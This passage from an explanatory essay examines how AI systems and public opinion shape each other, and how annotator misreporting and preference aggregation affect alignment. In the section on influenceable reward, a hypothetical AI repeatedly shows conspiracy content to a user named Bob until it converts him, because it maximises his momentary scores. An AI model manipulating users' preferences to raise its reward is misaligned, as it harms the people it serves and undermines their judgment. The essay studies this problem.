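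Opinions became less diverse on all four subjects, and each group converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps with an average near the middle, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

The instructions probably account for some of this. They described the authority as having expertise, required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and ruled out answering that the issue was complex, which left agents little room for a middle position. The agents also received no new evidence between rounds, whereas people can learn from their own experiences. Every agent ran on the same model as the authority, so a leaning built into that model could have produced agreement without any feedback. Repeating the simulation with an authority that never saw the group's opinions would help to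 separate the effect of feedback from that of the shared model.

### What the ChatGPT logs show

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a separate website. They removed conversations that looked automated, used a language model to list the concepts in the rest, and arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree from general to specific. They used the tree to score how varied the users' messages were, from 0 if the concepts were all the same to 1 if they were unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

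If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and it should start falling faster when OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data. The evidence for a fall over time was mixed. Variety in value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, while variety across all concepts fell for both groups.

The evidence for a change at new versions was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates the team could test, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other measures mostly showed the same pattern, but one rose after the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, by an amount that could be chance. The team then followed the 1% of users who used the site most, comparing each person with themselves over time. All six measures showed lower variety after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The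 fall in the main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance.

There are several other possible explanations for the falls:

- A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse more requests, and users adjust what they ask. This would change their messages immediately, without the model having learned anything from its users.
- Different people may have joined or left the site. The comparison within individuals guards against this, but only for the heaviest users.
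- Users may have moved some kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues consider this but doubt that it explains the large differences on value-laden subjects.
- An outside event, such as a big news story, may have fallen near an update. With three dates, one coincidence would matter a lot.
- The method fits one curve before each date and another after it, and can mistake a gradual bend for a sudden one.

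The most important limitation is that the score measures the variety of concepts people discuss, not how much they disagree. People arguing for and against the death penalty use many of the same concepts, so a group could discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing as much as ever, or discuss more subjects and agree about all of them. The logs also can't show that the new versions had learned from opinions that earlier versions had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why variety fell.

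An AI company could run a much better test by randomly giving half its users a version trained on recent conversations and the other half an otherwise identical version without that training. If the two groups' opinions then differed, that would be evidence for the loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers.

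### When outputs and preferences change together

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model people who have no fixed view of their own to return to. Each round has four steps:

1. The model produces several candidates, such as pictures or pieces of text.
2. A user picks one. Candidates that match the user's current preferences are more likely to win, by the same kind of formula as in RLHF.
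3. Developers retrain the model on the winners, sometimes mixed with *reference data* from a source outside the loop.
4. Users' preferences move part of the way towards the average of what the new model produces.

Without reference data, any item can take over. If there are ten kinds of picture, there are at least ten possible end states, and in each the model produces only one kind and users prefer that kind. The outcome depends on the starting point, because an item with a large enough early lead in both the model's output and users' preferences eventually crowds out the rest.

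The speed comes from repeated selection. Suppose two items start out equally common, and one matches users' preferences better by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are many candidates, and choices depend on the match as strongly as in the researchers' main experiments, each round multiplies the ratio of the better match to the other by 1.65. After ten rounds the better match is about 148 times as common, even if preferences haven't moved. If preferences also move towards it, the gap widens further.

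Wei and colleagues prove that if reference data make up a large enough share of the training data, the system reaches the same end state from every starting point, so the early lead no longer matters.

However, the theorem allows less than one-sixth of the training data to be user-selected, even if users choose almost at random. At the sharpness used in the experiments, the limit is less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues call the condition conservative. In their experiments, the system settled with far more user-selected data than the theorem allows, but the theorem doesn't cover those results.

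Researchers trained image generators on ten categories of small pictures, using a formula to simulate users. When the simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes and the developers added no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% reference data, spread evenly over the categories, the output stayed close to even in both cases.

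These results are weaker evidence about changing preferences than they seem. In the main experiments, preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and less than a fifth of the way in 20 rounds. The users also started out caring only about aeroplanes, so their preference for aeroplanes could not grow. Their selections were enough to fill the output with aeroplanes, even though their preferences had barely changed. The stability with 90% reference data follows mostly from the proportions, since aeroplanes would have made up only 19% of the training data even if users had picked nothing else.

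In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues looked for the lowest-cost way to protect minority categories with reference data. They assigned higher costs to rare pictures and required each of four categories, including frogs and horses, to make up at least 8% of the output. A mixture designed to meet this target did so with one-third reference data in the training set, at a cost of about 44,000 units. An even mixture met it with 80% reference data, at a cost of 65,600. With 50% reference data, the even mixture cost slightly less than the designed one but left all four categories below 8%.

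When the feedback loop between AI outputs and opinion has only one end state, that state depends on the reference data and how much of them the developers use. Whoever chooses the data therefore largely determines where the system ends up. This lets developers know in advance that they need to protect the reference data, which might be a better target for a campaign that could not shift users' ratings for long.

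### Where uninfluenced answers would come from

The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about what the loop leaves untouched.

| Model | What the AI system changes | What it leaves untouched | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Reported views, one round at a time | The public's own view | Settles, with the training bias enlarged |
| Hardt | Answers, according to the model's output | A fixed part of every answer | Settles on the order set by the fixed part |
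| Gauthier and colleagues | The data that train the reward model | People's preferences | The reward model can move away from what people want |
| Qiu and colleagues | Users' estimates and their confidence | Users' own measurements | Above the threshold, certainty about a wrong value |
| Wei and colleagues | The preferences themselves | Reference data only | One item takes over, or a single mixture if there are enough reference data |

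The usual remedy is to add fresh answers from outside the loop. Hardt proves that even a shrinking share of such answers is eventually enough, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. For example, shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on would work.

Keeping all the old data can slow the correction of a model's errors by fresh data. Suppose a model starts out wrong, and in each round a tenth of the added data is fresh and the model generates the rest. If developers train only on the latest round, the error halves in about seven rounds. If they train on all the data, and the first batch was as large as each later one, Hardt's formula implies that this takes about 1,500 rounds.

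The harder problem is finding fresh answers once most people have used AI for years, because using AI can change their opinions. By contrast, reference data were easy to get in the image experiments because a photograph of a frog stays the same however many people use image generators.

One source is people who don't use AI. They may differ from users in other ways, and they still read AI-written text and talk to people who use AI. Suppose half of the answers in the worked example come from non-users whose own view is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The criterion settles at 0.55, as it did with no fresh answers, but now because of the choice of respondents. If the non-users share the public's view of 0.3 but have absorbed half as much influence as users, the criterion settles at 0.43 instead of 0.38.

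Developers can also use answers collected before the system existed. Nothing can influence these answers any more, but they miss every later change of mind, including changes unrelated to AI. Freedman's imagined AI of 1956 would have had all the answers of this kind it needed. Developers who use old data as a fixed reference therefore have to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, an ethical question that none of these models resolves.

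Asking the same panel repeatedly can give misleading results. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) shows that the guarantees about what a sample reveals weaken as more of the people in it change after deployment. In the worst case, the panel moves towards the system's predictions while the wider population moves away from them, so the panel's answers support a criterion that the public is rejecting.

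Developers may be able to estimate the public's own view without finding uninfluenced people, by giving random groups systems with different criteria. In the worked example, suppose one group's system has a criterion of 0.4 and another's has 0.6, and the groups report views of 0.38 and 0.54. The answers differ by 0.16 and the criteria by 0.2, so the influence is 80%. Removing that influence from either group's answer gives the public's own view, 0.3. For the first group, the calculation is (0.38 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.2. Unlike Hardt's calculation from successive models, this one uses the answers themselves, so bias added later in training doesn't affect it.

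The calculation magnifies errors, though. Dividing by 0.2 turns an error of 0.02 in a group's average answer into one of 0.1 in the estimate, and stronger influence magnifies errors more. The method also requires deliberately shifting some people's opinions to measure the effect. It can only remove influence that differs between the groups. People in both groups would still use other companies' chatbots and read AI-written text, and the calculation would count any views they absorbed from those sources as their own.

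## Arguments about the authority of manipulated or AI-shaped judgments

Even if developers could measure the public's own view exactly, they would still need a reason to make an AI follow it. That reason determines how much harm it does when people misreport their views or an AI influences them.

### Three reasons to follow an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that annotators can play.

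Under the *extension* model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so they should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne finds this model in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

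Under the *evidence* model, an answer gives designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.

Under the *authority* model, the answers bind the designers because of who gave them. The annotators act like a small legislature, which can decide what the system does without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne thinks this requires the annotators to be a random or representative sample of the public, and probably also requires the designers to have agreed to be bound by the answers.

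Coyne doesn't discuss misreporting, but each model implies a different verdict on it. Under the extension model, misreporting is at most a breach of instructions. If company policy counts a joke as offensive, an annotator who finds it harmless does the job properly by marking it offensive and breaches instructions by giving a candid opinion. Designers can detect departures from instructions, whether dishonest or candid, by mixing in questions they have already answered.

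Under the evidence model, a misreport corrupts a measurement. Suppose 101 people answer a factual question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 20 of them instead always back the wrong answer, the majority will be right only about a third of the time. When designers want to know what a community thinks, they are trying to measure the exact split of opinion, so misreports do damage even if they leave the majority unchanged.

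Under the authority model, a misreport is a political tactic. Legislators trade votes and support compromises they dislike, and few people call those votes false. Strategic misreporting is therefore largely acceptable under this model, but invented participants are a serious problem. A bot would have no right to cast a citizen's vote even if it predicted that vote perfectly, although its correct answer to a question about dosage would still be useful evidence.

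Answers can be poor evidence of how people normally behave and still be legitimate votes on how an AI should behave. One example is the answers of people who rejected low offers because they thought they were training an AI.

Coyne argues that designers can't combine the authority and extension models, because discarding annotators who disagree with the staff destroys the independence that gave the annotators authority. A company that advertises public authority but keeps control can also appear to share responsibility for harm for which it alone is responsible. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI decided for itself which amendments to adopt, so participants supplied evidence about opinion rather than binding votes. They could therefore hardly defend a slanted answer as a legislator's tactic.

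Coyne recommends a different way of making decisions for each kind of question. A company may set its chatbot's tone itself, but it should consult the community about offensiveness and seek binding public input on political controversies. On this view, whether strategic answers are tolerable or damaging depends on the subject.

### The case for strategic voting

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, defend strategic voting in democratic decisions. They first answer the charge that it is dishonest, using the 2000 US presidential election as an example. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives a simplified version of the Florida vote in which 49% of voters favour Bush, 40% Gore and 11% Nader, and Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Bush wins if everybody votes for their favourite, but Gore wins with 51% if Nader's supporters switch to him.

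Dowding and van Hees call this *sincere manipulation*. These voters choose Gore because they want him to win, given what is achievable, much as someone who can't afford champagne buys beer.

Other manipulation is insincere. Suppose a committee of four keeps the status quo unless one of two proposals, Y and Z, gets more first-place votes than any other option. Two members rank Z first, one ranks Y first, and the fourth prefers the status quo, then Y, then Z. If everyone votes honestly, Z wins. But the fourth member can preserve the status quo by ranking Y first, which ties Y with Z, even though that member doesn't want Y to win.

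Dowding and van Hees prove under which voting rules any group able to gain by misreporting could also gain sincerely. These are the rules under which a winning option always still wins after some voters move it to the top of their ballots. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, is one of them.

The Borda count, which pooled chatbot ratings resemble, allows lies that have no sincere equivalent. In the earlier example with five annotators, reply B won because its two supporters falsely put A last. If they return to their honest ballots, A wins, even though both still rank B first. The forty judges' report of p = 1.5, a value that none of them wanted the system to use, has no sincere equivalent either. So this part of the defence fits a vote between a few options much better than it fits the averages and pooled ratings that AI developers use.

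Dowding and van Hees also answer five objections to strategic voting from Mark Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis: it favours the skilled, wastes effort on finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, obscures politicians' voting records and makes results hard to predict. They reply that most of these complaints are about unequal information. They argue that the chance to vote strategically gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting rule works and what their neighbours think, which a democracy should encourage.

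Dowding and van Hees add that people can deceive one another even when the voting rule gives them no reason to misreport their preferences. In a two-candidate race, supporters of the trailing candidate can pretend that the leader is certain to win so that the leader's voters stay at home. They consider unpredictability the strongest objection to manipulation, and concede that manipulation may be very harmful in some cases.

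### Unequal skill and lost information

The egalitarian reply is that the people who learn to vote strategically may not be a fair sample. In recent British elections, older voters behaved more strategically than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, although these gaps were smaller than the gaps in turnout. *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism* (Mraz 2025) argues that when only one side has to vote for a lesser evil, its members bear a greater moral burden than their opponents, and that this inequality is wrong in itself.

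The argument that people can simply inform themselves is weaker in AI training, because paid annotators can rarely find out how others are answering, while an organised group can pool what its members see. A language model that worked out everyone's best strategic answer would narrow the gap in skill. But people could use it without learning anything about the rule or each other, and that learning was the benefit Dowding and van Hees hoped for.

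The loss of information is a more serious problem for AI than for elections. An election only has to produce a winner, so nobody needs to conclude from a tactical vote for Gore that the voter likes his policies. But a learned criterion describes what people want, and developers then apply it to cases nobody voted on.

In the averaging game, the 60% majority claimed to favour people who cross the road illegally only to cancel out the minority's opposite view. If the developers later reuse only the majority's answers, for a region where the minority doesn't live, nothing cancels the false claim. The program's priorities then point 41.8° away from what the majority wants, so it decides about 23% of cases against the wishes of the people who trained it.

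### The publicity problem

Developers who want candid ratings must decide how much to tell people about what the ratings are for. Suppose they ask people to rate a joke's offensiveness from 0 to 10, and will stop a chatbot from telling it if the average is above 5. A person who thinks the joke is a 6 has a reason to answer 10 if they know the rule, because that raises the average. If they don't know it, they will probably answer 6, but they will have helped decide what the chatbot may say without agreeing to.

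Endriss lists hiding information from potential manipulators among the approaches to strategic voting. How objectionable secrecy is depends on the annotators' role:

- **Extension.** The problem hardly arises. Designers want annotators to apply company policy, so they can publish it in full.
- **Evidence.** Some secrecy is defensible. People can agree to help train a model without knowing the exact formula, provided that they know the general purpose and can refuse.
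- **Authority.** Secrecy defeats the purpose, because people can't exercise authority over a decision they don't know they are making. Coyne notes that asking whether the system should be able to produce an output, instead of whether the output is offensive, invites annotators to decide and not merely to describe.

Secret rules also tend to become known. Students in the budget experiment soon learned to exploit an averaging rule once they saw its results. If a rule leaks, the people who hear of it first gain an advantage, so keeping a formula secret can widen the gap in people's skill at manipulating it.

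One solution is to ask whether the chatbot may tell the joke, yes or no, and follow the majority. The developers can then announce everything, because that rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their view. But a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and the impossibility theorems apply again when there are three or more options. When the developers need ratings, they could announce the purpose and the rule but hold back all results until everybody has answered. That protects consent better than a secret rule, and a manipulator still wouldn't know the other answers, at least until the next survey.

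### Which version of a person should count

AI influence differs from strategic manipulation because people report their changed beliefs honestly. Their answers still show what they now think, but are weaker evidence about facts because they are no longer independent. A hundred people repeating what one chatbot told them add little to what the chatbot said. The authority model is the hardest to apply. Voters are free to change their minds for any reason, including a bad one, but a public can't give a developer independent instructions if the developer's own product supplied its opinions.

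Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why a better formula doesn't solve the problem. Standard training assumes that a person scores an AI's actions in one fixed way. Their model lets the scoring depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. Behaviour that scores best in one state of mind may then score worst in another.

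In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown this content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the AI stops showing it, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the AI maximises *real-time reward*, which scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Influencing Bob loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, while doing nothing scores 0. Influencing him therefore earns a total of 100 after three steps and 800 after ten, so the AI converts him and never stops influencing him, although he objected at the outset. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

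Using *initial reward*, which scores everything that follows by the preferences a person starts with, can lock people into those preferences. If the developers surveyed Bob after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way and pull him back whenever he recovered. Initial reward can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He hates the life, scoring it at −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his former self would have approved.

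Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the AI's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so even one step of influence on Bob pays |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people in, or make them miserable |
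| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and would still push the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often permits little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still rewards clickbait |
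| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody must choose the set, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences a person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

They compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

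Bob's scores alone don't show which influence is acceptable, because the same scores would fit a child who hates the first piano lessons, comes to love playing, and loses interest whenever the lessons stop. Many people would want the teacher to persist but the AI to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that does very little or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate.

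"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" suggests that its analysis could also cover a group whose combined preferences change. Applied to public judgments, the analysis shows a weakness in each source of data that developers might use to break the feedback loop. Retraining on the latest survey resembles the paper's "final reward", and relying on answers from before the system existed resembles its "initial reward". Subtracting the AI's measured influence comes closest to its "natural shifts reward". This would remove the effects of manipulation, but also any change of mind that people had good reason for. If a chatbot correctly told people that a sentencing law had put innocent people in prison, and they turned against the law, subtracting the chatbot's influence would restore their old opinion.

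### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose to regulate how. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The AI may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

1. It must not create too much conflict between these layers.
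2. The person must be able to endorse the result on looking back.
3. The total change it causes must stay within a budget.
4. It must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what somebody wants, it should keep their options open.

The influence budget has the clearest mathematics. At each step, the developers measure the distance between the person's expected preferences and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They set one limit for each distance and another for the sum. In the earlier example of a biased loop, the public's own view was 0.3, and the first three rounds moved its reported view to 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40. The distances are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10, which add up to 0.21, so the loop would exceed a total limit of 0.2 in the third round, well before the reported view settled at 0.50.

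That only works if the developers know the baseline of 0.3, which becomes hard to find once most people use AI. Kanwal and Tran also intend the limit on each step to control the speed of change, but as written it restricts only the distance from the baseline, so a system could reach the limit in one step.

The other constraints depend on the budget more than they may seem to. The endorsement test uses the person's final preferences, so a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The rule about factual beliefs would restrain chatbots that persuade with false claims, but it is designed not to cover moral disagreement. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget and the choice of baseline. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction or discrimination.

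### Moral choices that aggregation doesn't remove

Somebody has to choose the baseline and the budget, so these proposals still require the kind of moral choices that developers hoped to avoid by consulting the public. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments never avoids moral choices but moves them into the design of the procedure, where they are often hidden. Designers still decide who has a say, how to represent and weigh the answers, and which aggregation rule to use.

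Their running example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous picture of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect children. If the program counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If any consideration against an option counts as a veto, neither option is acceptable. The two rules therefore give different results even if the public agrees on every consideration.

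Strategyproof rules are no exception, since choosing between a median and a random dictatorship is a decision about how much say minorities should have.

Baum and Slavkovik also suggest leaving some matters out of the collective decision, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's condition that individuals should have the final say over certain questions. Someone who objects to nudity could set their own phone to block it, whatever the majority thinks. This would remove much of the reason for misreporting, since nobody's answer would control anyone else's phone. Individual control wouldn't stop the phone's assistant from gradually changing its owner's views, and it can't settle shared questions such as how a self-driving car should behave.

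On shared questions, they ask designers to state their moral assumptions openly, let people challenge them, and remain willing to revise them. But each revision may draw on opinions that the previous version of the system helped to form.
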